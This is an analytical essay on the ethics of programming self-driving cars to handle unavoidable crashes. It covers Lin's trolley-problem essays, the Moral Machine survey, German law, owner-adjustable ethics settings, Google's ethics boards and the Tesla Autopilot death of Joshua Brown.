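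The organizers add up the first three answers about motorcyclists and conclude that 78% didn't want the car to use what it could sense. This reads too much into the vote for braking. Braking helps whoever the car hits, so a person could choose it without having any view about helmets.

In answer to a general question about unavoidable crashes, 52% of respondents wanted to minimize overall harm to passengers and pedestrians. Yet only 2% would hit the helmeted rider, as that principle requires in Lin's example. Many people seem to support the principle until they see whom it hurts. Respondents were more willing to hit the SUV, perhaps because, as the organizers suggest, nobody does anything wrong by driving a compact car, whereas riding without a helmet is illegal in many places.

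Open Roboethics initiative's *Results* also quotes Lin's warning about the 30% option. He says the company might be legally liable if a car has information that could have saved a life and ignores it, so the car may need to avoid collecting that information. That would be difficult, because a camera that can follow a motorcyclist will usually record the helmet too, and engineers could at most stop the software from labeling it.

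Lin took the question to a larger audience in December 2015 with a short animated film for TED-Ed, TED's education arm. Robohub's *The ethical dilemma of self-driving cars* (2015) introduced the film with the same premise as the essays, that the cars will be safer than human drivers but can't avoid every accident, and someone must program them for the accidents they can't avoid.

### Do real cars face trolley problems?

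Many people who work on automated driving think these examples have received far too much attention. One commentator on Robohub complains that the question journalists, regulators and academics asked him most often was whom a car should kill. A working group he belonged to briefly listed the trolley problem among the most significant barriers to fully automated vehicles.

Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, a paper for the Brookings Institution, gives a technical reason for the complaint. A car's sensors have a limited range and their data takes time to process, so the car never has a complete and certain picture of what is around it. Its software works with probabilities, for example that a shape ahead is a cyclist and that the cyclist will go straight. For each possible action, the software estimates how the scene is likely to change and how much "reward" (a score that engineers define)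 will follow. Later rewards count for less than immediate ones. The car takes the action with the highest expected total reward, then senses the result, updates its probabilities and repeats the calculation. Engineers call this a partially observed Markov decision process. The person at the trolley switch, by contrast, makes one choice and knows what will follow.

Roff also objects that dilemmas can't teach a car anything. Engineers would have to run the car through them hundreds or thousands of times and score the outcomes. To do that, they would need to know the right answer, and philosophers have not agreed on one.

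Her account of the engineering is a good reason not to imagine a car choosing between two certain deaths, but not all of Lin's examples assume certainty. In one, a car on a cliff road is about to collide with another car carrying five people. It could instead drive off the cliff, which would certainly kill its single passenger. If each of the six people has a one in ten chance of dying in the collision, the expected number of deaths is 0.6, so a car that minimizes expected deaths stays on the road. It should drive off the cliff only if each person's chance of dying in the collision is above one in six.

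That threshold depends on counting everyone equally. If the programmer counts the car's passenger twice, the car stays on the road until the chance of death reaches two in seven. At a chance of one in four, this program and the one that counts everyone equally would do opposite things, even though both use the same probabilities. Better sensors would improve the estimate of one in four, but they couldn't determine how much the passenger should count.

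LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, makes a different objection from Roff's. He grants that cars may occasionally face something like a trolley problem and will need some way to react. But he objects to researchers using dilemmas as benchmarks, scoring a machine as more ethical the more closely its answers match those of people in a survey. Such a score measures agreement with popular opinion. Philosophers use dilemmas to find out why two similar cases seem morally different, and a dilemma has no agreed correct answer against which to score a machine. This criticism hardly applies to Lin, who says in his chapter that he cares less about the answer than about how people reason toward it.

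Lin had answered the objection that such cases are unrealistic as early as the Atlantic essay. He wrote that programmers must tell the car how to act in every foreseeable situation, however unlikely, and give it principles for the rest. This fits a car that follows written rules better than one that learns. In Stanford CIS's *Self-Driving Cars Will Teach Themselves to Save Lives—But Also Take Them*, Lin himself says that a choice people program involves forethought and one the machine learns does not. If so, his argument about responsibility is weaker for cars that learn, but it still applies in part because people decide what the car gets rewarded for.

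In 2017 Lin returned to the subject in Forbes with "Robot Cars and Fake Ethical Dilemmas." Roff quotes his defense from that year, that the trolley problem "isolates and stress-tests" assumptions about unavoidable crashes, such as whether numbers matter and whether killing is worse than letting die. In the chapter Lin compares this to sending spiders into space to see how they spin webs without gravity, where it would be silly to object that spiders don't live in space. Roff accepts that philosophers can use imaginary cases this way, but doubts that such cases suit every purpose. Lin partly agrees. According to Stanford CIS's *Modern variations on the 'Trolley Problem' meme*, he calls the problem a great teaching tool for engineers, but says its fame can keep people from considering other dilemmas.

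### The Moral Machine survey

The argument started again in October 2018, when Edmond Awad of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and colleagues published the results of their Moral Machine experiment. About 2.3 million volunteers had judged nearly 40 million scenarios in an online game in which a runaway self-driving car must hit one group or another. They strongly preferred to save people over pets, groups over individuals, and children over the elderly. They also preferred to save people carrying briefcases over people in tattered coats. According to Scientific American, they showed no preference for letting the car stay on course over making it swerve.

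Of the half a million players who gave details about themselves, three quarters were male, and the most common age was 18. Noah Goodall, a transportation researcher in Virginia, objected that some popular answers, such as saving dogs over criminals, were unethical. He also found the scenarios barely plausible, because the car would have to lose its brakes at highway speed in a pedestrian zone. Aimee van Wynsberghe, then at Delft University of Technology, said that assuming perfect knowledge was a "fatal shortcoming."

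Such cases are rare but do occur. In 2014 a truck driver's brakes failed on a hill in Ithaca, New York, and he had to choose between hitting construction workers and hitting a café. He hit the café and killed a bartender.

Lin defended the survey by saying that it was contrived in the same way as most science experiments, and that it helped to find disagreements people need to discuss. He did not treat the majority's answers as correct. Unlike the players, he said letting someone die is a lesser evil than killing, though he wondered whether this holds when ten people would die instead of one. His most important reply was that the core problem would come up repeatedly in everyday driving, even without a "crazy crash dilemma."

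This last version of Lin's claim withstands the criticism best. When a car passes a cyclist, moving left makes it less likely to hit the cyclist but more likely to hit an oncoming car, and physics doesn't determine how to weigh one risk against the other. Roff's account of the engineering supports this, since somebody has to define the reward. She calls for scrutiny of the engineers who set a car's objectives, and Lin similarly says that companies should explain publicly how they weigh the risks.

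In 2018, a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. LaCroix reports that the car's software kept changing its classification of her, from vehicle to person to other object, and made no allowance for jaywalking pedestrians. Nobody had to choose between two victims, but people had decided in advance which pedestrians the car should expect, and that decision had moral consequences whether or not they noticed. Her death shows why such design choices matter more than the question of helmets. In Stanford CIS's *Morality, ethics of a self-driving car*, Lin says that some carmakers deny having an ethics problem while constantly making this kind of judgment about what a car will "see" and how it will respond.

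The stronger claim, that programmers must settle trolley problems before cars can go on the road, is wrong. A company can give its cars a general policy of slowing down early and staying in lane, and improve it as evidence comes in, without ranking possible victims. Choosing such a policy is still a moral choice, and Lin is right that braking isn't always safest, for instance on a wet road with a truck close behind.

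### What German law decides

Lin opens his 2015 chapter with a car that must hit either an eight-year-old girl or an 80-year-old woman. Many people would save the girl because she has more of her life ahead of her. Lin says that choosing by age is discrimination under the code of ethics of the IEEE, a professional body for engineers. He also finds it hard to see how German law could allow a car that did this, since the constitution protects life and human dignity.

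Lin was right about Germany. Its Autonomous Driving Act of July 2021 requires self-driving cars to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. When some harm is unavoidable, the system must put protecting human life first. If the car can only choose between harming different people, it may not weigh them by personal characteristics. A 2022 decree adds that the car may not put its occupants' lives above those of people outside. Germany adopted this rule after a Mercedes representative said the company's cars would put their occupants first.

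These provisions rule out choosing by age and always hitting the lightest vehicle to protect the car's own passengers. They don't clearly settle the helmet case, because a helmet is not a personal characteristic like age, and the duty to reduce harm could mean hitting the rider who wears one. European Union rules of August 2022 contain similar bans, but under them, cars should also take the vulnerability of road users into account. A rider without a helmet is more vulnerable, so the rules might even lead to the outcome that bothered Lin, in which the rider with a helmet is penalized for being cautious.

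The German act also doesn't say whether a car may hit one person to save five. The government's ethics commission had disagreed about this in 2017. Some of its reasoning followed the court ruling on hijacked airliners that Lin cited in his testimony on killer robots. That ruling forbids the state to sacrifice innocent people for others. But the commission also recognized that a programmer doesn't know who the victims will be, so a rule that lowers everyone's risk equally is in everyone's interest when it is written, including those it later kills. The commission generally rejected offsetting lives against each other, but thought that reducing the number of victims might be permissible when all of them were already in danger. The act neither bans offsetting nor requires cars to save the greater number, which leaves much of the choice to manufacturers.

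### What Waymo's record shows

When Lin wrote his first essays on robot cars, people could only predict that the cars would save lives. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, has since analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. It reports that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been (Fortune, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans…*).

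This is good evidence for the consequentialist side of the July 2013 question, though it concerns injury crashes and Lin was writing about deaths. Where human drivers would have had 100 such crashes, Waymo's cars had about 18. The total can't show whether those 18 would have happened anyway or injured people who would otherwise have been safe. To answer Lin's worry about different victims, researchers would need to know who was hurt and how the risk changed for each group, such as pedestrians, cyclists and passengers.

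The record is also almost no help in deciding how a car should choose between victims, because such choices are so rare that a car could handle every one badly and still have an excellent total. The figure does suggest that preventing crashes matters far more to the number of people hurt than deciding whom to hit. Waymo's trouble in November 2026 was also more ordinary than a choice between victims. California barred its driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

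## Essays on who should decide: car owners, manufacturers and company ethics boards

In his first essays on crashes, Lin mostly assumed that programmers would decide how a robot car weighs one person's safety against another's. In *Here's a terrible idea*, an August essay for Wired, Lin (2014) considered letting the customer decide instead.

### Lin's case against adjustable cars

Lin opens by asking readers to imagine losing their minds and aiming their car at five strangers. By the time they realize what they are doing, it is too late to brake. The car takes over the steering and swerves right, killing one person.

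People disagree about what a car should do, so letting each owner choose an "ethics setting" may seem appealing. One owner could tell the car to value his life over everyone else's, another could have it count all lives equally and minimize harm, and a third could have it keep her legal liability and costs as low as possible. Manufacturers might like the idea too, since it seems unfair to blame them for a customer's choice.

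Lin objects that a setting "merely punts responsibility from manufacturer to customer." The pedestrian still dies, and someone still has to justify the choice. Lin has also said that manufacturers would love "to create autonomous machines but to not take responsibility for them," which he calls wishful thinking (Stanford CIS's *When a robot takes the wheel, who's in charge?*).

His other objection is that an injury caused by the setting "may be premeditated if it's foreseen." This extends his point about programmers' forethought to owners, and the reply is again that foreseeing a death is different from planning one. A father who buys a heavy SUV to protect his children may know that it endangers people in small cars, but nobody would call a death in one of those cars premeditated. An ethics setting is more troubling than an SUV because it is an instruction about whom to endanger, though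 how much more troubling depends on the instruction.

Lin's own views show how hard the choice would be. He told a reporter that he wouldn't want his car to trade his life for one or two others, but that protecting him "no matter how many victims" seemed plain wrong (Stanford CIS's *Should a Driverless Car Decide Who Lives or Dies?*). In Stanford CIS's *Automated cars and AI*, though, he suggests that a car could reasonably put a cyclist's safety above its driver's, because whoever introduces a risk should perhaps bear it. These two views would conflict if his car had to choose between him and one cyclist.

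### Is choosing a setting like choosing a treatment?

Jason Millar, who taught robot ethics at Carleton University in Ottawa, had defended letting users choose two months before Lin attacked the idea. In Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014), he describes an autonomous car approaching a narrow tunnel on a mountain road. A child trips and falls in front of the entrance. The car can either hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger.

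Millar says this question has no correct answer that a designer could apply to everyone. He sees it as an end-of-life decision for the passenger, and in medicine such decisions generally belong to the patient. Doctors don't force chemotherapy on someone who refuses it, and they ask dying patients whether they want to be resuscitated. A designer who fixes the car's answer in advance is guilty of what Millar calls "paternalism by design." He thinks designers should ask only when the decision is serious enough, much as doctors do with consent, because asking about everything would delay a technology that could save many lives.

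The comparison is weak because a patient who refuses chemotherapy risks her own life, while a passenger who tells the car to stay on course risks the child's. Informed consent has never given patients the right to make a stranger die for them. It does support another of Millar's examples, an old woman who would always sacrifice herself to save a child. A carmaker could respect her wishes by letting owners accept more risk than the law requires, but not shift more of it onto others. Even then, she shouldn't be able to accept that risk on behalf of the other people in her car.

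Perhaps few people would want that option. In *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, the philosopher Tomislav Bracanović cites a poll reported by Millar in which 64% of participants said they would sacrifice a child to save themselves.

### The Ethical Knob

*The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) examines how the law might treat a car with a dial that runs from altruist to egoist, with an impartial setting in the middle. The dial gives the passenger's life a weight between 0 and 1, and the life of a third party, such as a pedestrian, gets the remainder. For each action, the car multiplies the weight of the person at risk by their probability of dying, then takes the action with the lower score.

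In one of their examples, swerving has a 0.5 probability of killing the passenger and going straight has a 0.7 probability of killing the third party.

| Weights (passenger, third party) | Score for swerving | Score for going straight | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 | Swerves |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 | Goes straight |

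The car changes its behavior at a passenger weight of about 0.58, where the passenger's life counts 1.4 times as much as the other person's. An owner who chooses a weight of 0.6 avoids a 50% risk of death and puts a 70% risk on someone else.

This supports Lin up to a point. The owner's choice changed the outcome, and the owner may have made it months earlier, in no danger and with plenty of time to think. But the owner knew nothing about this pedestrian and presumably hoped there would never be a crash. A weight of 0.6 is also only mildly selfish, since it changes what the car does only when the other person's risk is between 1 and 1.5 times the passenger's. The owner's choice looks more like knowingly risking other people's lives than planning to kill someone.

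The word "premeditated" fits better at the selfish end of the dial. Contissa and colleagues imagine an owner who values his own life 99 times as much as anyone else's. His car would stay on course and certainly kill someone else to spare him a 2% chance of dying. An owner who picks this setting has decided in advance that a stranger should die for a small gain in his own safety.

### Could an owner plead necessity?

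In many legal systems, people who harm someone else to escape a serious danger may have a defense of necessity. Schuster (2023), in *Coping with Moral Dilemmas in German Criminal Law Theory and Justice*, recalls the classic case of two shipwrecked people and a floating plank that can hold only one of them. Contissa and colleagues think a human driver who stays on course to save his own life might have this defense, even if several pedestrians die.

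A programmer is in a weaker legal position because his own life isn't in danger. Contissa and colleagues doubt that any legal system would let him program a car to kill several pedestrians to save one passenger. If the passenger chooses the setting, the person choosing is also the one in danger, so the defense may apply again. This gives manufacturers a legal reason to prefer the dial.

Lin's point about forethought is a problem for the necessity defense, which normally requires a present danger. Someone adjusting a dial in the garage isn't in danger the way someone struggling in the water is. Contissa and colleagues themselves say that a driver who chose in advance can't claim to have merely let the car continue instead of steering it into someone. They need to explain why forethought rules out that excuse but not necessity. They could answer that the danger is present when the car carries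 out the instruction.

The harm must also be proportionate to the danger. A court might accept a 50% risk of death against a 70% risk, but it should reject a 2% risk against certain death. Contissa and colleagues also doubt that the defense would cover the extreme case, and they want regulators or courts to set a limit. Even an owner with a valid defense might have to pay damages, and a selfish setting should mean a higher insurance premium. Citing Lin's essay, they add that a manufacturer would also be liable if it sold a dial with illegal settings. So a dial might shift some responsibility to the owner, but the company would still have to decide which settings to offer.

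### One setting for everyone

In a 2017 paper, Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller focus on the combined effect of car owners' choices. They compare a personal ethics setting, which each user picks, with a mandatory ethics setting, which the state requires in every car. They argue that personal settings would create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does what is best for himself and everyone ends up worse off.

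The table uses invented numbers to show how this could happen. Each cell gives your yearly risk of dying in traffic, in deaths per million people. Setting your own car to protect you lowers your risk by 1, but if everyone else does the same with their cars, your risk rises by 3.

| | Other cars minimize total harm | Other cars protect their own passengers |
|---|---|---|
| **Your car minimizes total harm** | 4 | 7 |
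| **Your car protects you** | 3 | 6 |

Whatever the others do, you are safer with the selfish setting. But everyone else can reason the same way, so everyone ends up with a risk of 6 instead of 4. Nobody can fix this alone, because anyone who switches back to the unselfish setting faces a risk of 7. Gogoll and Müller conclude that the government should require all cars to follow one maxim, "Minimize the harm for all people affected!"

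The argument works if selfish cars harm other people more than they benefit their owners. That is plausible when a car kills several pedestrians to save one passenger. The argument is also easier to accept for people who are sometimes passengers and sometimes pedestrians. Someone who drives alone every day and rarely walks might be better off if everyone had the selfish setting, and would need a moral reason to give it up.

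The state would also have to decide what minimizing harm means. Contissa and colleagues describe a car that can go straight, with a 0.9 probability of killing one pedestrian, or swerve, with a 0.6 probability of killing each of three passers-by. A car that minimizes expected deaths would go straight, since that gives 0.9 expected deaths instead of 1.8. But Derek Leben has proposed a rule, based on John Rawls's theory of justice, that the car should minimize the risk to the worst-off person. That car would swerve, because the highest risk anyone faced would then be 0.6 instead of 0.9. Contissa and colleagues find this counterintuitive. If the four people didn't know which of them would be where, each would have a 45% chance of dying if the car swerved and a 22.5% chance if it went straight.

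People may also refuse to buy a car that might sacrifice them. For *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022) surveyed 186 people in the UK and 346 in Japan, asking them to imagine driverless cars that were much safer than ordinary ones and cost no more. In both countries, people were less willing to buy a car with a mandatory ethical setting than one that let them choose the setting. Most of the British respondents preferred cars that saved the most lives or their own family members, while the Japanese respondents preferred cars that saved pedestrians.

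A better rule can lead to more deaths if it means fewer people buy the cars. Suppose that human drivers would cause 100 deaths if they did all the driving, and that driverless cars would cause 10 with personal settings or 9 with a mandatory one. If 60% of drivers switched with personal settings but only 50% with a mandatory one, there would be 46 deaths with personal settings and 54.5 with the mandatory one. These figures are also invented, but they show that a small drop in sales could outweigh the rule's benefit. However, people's answers about imaginary cars are weak evidence of what they will buy, and people who hail driverless taxis aren't buying a car.

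### A car that doesn't choose

Bracanović rejects both kinds of setting. He expects most owners to choose a selfish one, which he says treats other people merely as a means. You can assume that a delivery driver agrees to bring you a pizza, but not that he agrees to let your car run him over so that it doesn't hit a truck.

Bracanović thinks a mandatory setting has the same fault, except that the state does the sacrificing and also takes a moral decision away from the individual. He adds an argument meant to persuade utilitarians, based on John Harris's "survival lottery", a thought experiment in which a computer picks healthy people at random and doctors kill them for their organs, saving two or more patients each time. Most people would reject the lottery even though it saves lives, partly because everyone would live in fear of it. Bracanović thinks cars programmed to sacrifice people would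 cause similar fear. He prefers cars with no rule for choosing one life over another, though he concedes that a mandatory setting would save more lives.

The comparison with the lottery is not very convincing. The lottery kills people who were in no danger, while a mandatory setting matters only when a crash is about to kill someone anyway, and the setting could lower almost everyone's risk. Bracanović's utilitarian argument also depends on how people would actually feel, which he says he isn't trying to settle. His proposal doesn't remove the moral choice either, since even a car that only brakes in its lane follows a policy that somebody chose.

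There is no good evidence that any company offers owners an ethics setting in 2026, and researchers still discuss the idea mainly as a proposal. *Goodness behind a wheel* describes scholars' calls to build ethical settings into cars. In August 2026, *The Ethical Decision Head* proposed a component with a utilitarian version and a Kantian one, both trained on people's judgments. That would leave much of the decision to the people who supply those judgments. A German carmaker couldn't legally sell the selfish setting at home, because German rules forbid self-driving cars from putting their occupants' lives first.

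### Google's two ethics boards

When the law leaves a choice open and owners can't adjust the car's ethics settings, the company decides. In February 2014, Lin and Evan Selinger, a philosopher at Rochester Institute of Technology, asked in a Forbes essay about Google how companies supervise such decisions. Google had just spent nearly half a billion dollars on DeepMind, a British AI company that had insisted on an ethics board as part of the deal.

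An extract in the business-ethics newsletter Ethikos (2014) lists some of the theories then circulating about Google's plans. One was that Google was building a robot army, since it had bought seven robotics companies in December alone, including one with military contracts. Another was that it only wanted a better search engine. Lin and Selinger asked "what exactly is DeepMind so worried about" that it demanded an ethics board. The question was fair, though a company might ask for a board out of general caution, even if it had developed nothing alarming.

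Lin said that the board should merely raise issues that software designers might not consider (Stanford CIS's *More on DeepMind*). A board can do that without any power over the company, but outsiders then cannot tell whether the company listens to it.

The public learned little more about the board. Three years after the purchase, The Guardian's *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* (2017) recounted that the board had first become known through a leak. Senior people at DeepMind had since confirmed that it existed and presented it as a sign of the company's leadership on AI ethics. This is much less open than what Lin recommends for cars, where he wants companies to make their ethics programming transparent and be able to defend it.

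Google tried again in 2019, this time in public. Its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council was to have eight members and meet four times that year, according to *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (Piper, 2019). One member was Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. Nearly 2,500 Google employees signed a petition to remove her, citing her views on transgender people, immigrants and the environment. Another member, Alessandro Acquisti, resigned. Google closed the council after little more than a week, saying it couldn't function as intended "in the current environment" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to employee criticism*).

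Lin and Selinger both commented in MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*. Lin complained that Google's ethics council had only one philosopher. He said people would have been suspicious of a council on AI law with only one lawyer, and that an ethics council likewise needs trained ethicists at its core. Selinger was more concerned about power, saying that Google's AI principles were so flexible that the company didn't have to sacrifice anything significant, and that a board needs "clear and robust institutional powers" and public accountability.

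Bryson (2019), a computer scientist who had agreed to serve on the council, disagrees with Lin in *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC*. She points out that ATEAC was an advisory council on technology, not an ethics board, so not every member needed to know ethics. She thinks its outspoken members would have tested Google's policy thoroughly, and that people are less safe because those members never got the chance.

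Selinger's criticism is the most important of the three. Ethicists can spot problems that engineers miss, but a company can ignore eight ethicists as easily as one. Lin's comparison with lawyers is also limited, because a company may end up in court if it ignores its lawyers but often faces no penalty for ignoring its philosophers.

### Tesla and the death of Joshua Brown

On May 7, 2016, Joshua Brown died when his Tesla Model S hit a truck that was turning left across a Florida highway. The car was in Autopilot mode, which steers, accelerates and brakes but requires the driver to stay in control. Brown was an enthusiast who had posted videos of himself driving hands-free, according to a case study from the Online Ethics Center. Tesla first commented publicly on June 30.

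The next day, in a Forbes essay, Lin asked whether Tesla was responsible and answered "Maybe" in the title. In its defense, Tesla said that Autopilot is off by default. To turn it on, drivers had to acknowledge that it was still in a public test phase, and the company told them to keep their hands on the wheel (Splinter's *One of Tesla's beta testers has died*).

This defense resembles the ethics setting, because in both cases the customer makes a choice beforehand and the company points to it after the crash. Lin's objection to the setting also applies to this defense. A driver who ignores a warning is partly to blame, but the company still designed a system that makes it easy to stop paying attention. Bryant Walker Smith, the law professor whose work Lin had used in 2013, said that warning about misuse doesn't give Tesla a "get-out-of-liability-free card" (Stanford CIS's *Experts*). US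 safety investigators found that Brown had been inattentive. Stanford CIS (2018) published the reply that carmakers can foresee inattention and should design for it.

Lin also wrote about the crash in *Tesla Autopilot Crash*, an essay for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had told a reporter to "do the bloody math," claiming that Autopilot would save about half a million lives a year if every car had it. Lin agrees that numbers matter but says that "ethics is more than math." He repeats his 2013 point that robot cars may kill different people from the ones they save. Brown may have been one of those victims. Lin says that a driver in an ordinary car would have been watching the road, seen the truck and braked or swerved.

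Lin is a little too confident here, because people without Autopilot also fail to see trucks. But he is right that Musk's figure couldn't settle who was to blame. Even if Autopilot saved half a million people a year, Tesla could still be at fault for a death that a better design would have prevented, just as a hospital that saves thousands of patients is still responsible for one it harms through carelessness. *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a comparative legal study, reports that Brown's crash led to no action against Tesla, but a company can escape legal action and still share the moral blame.
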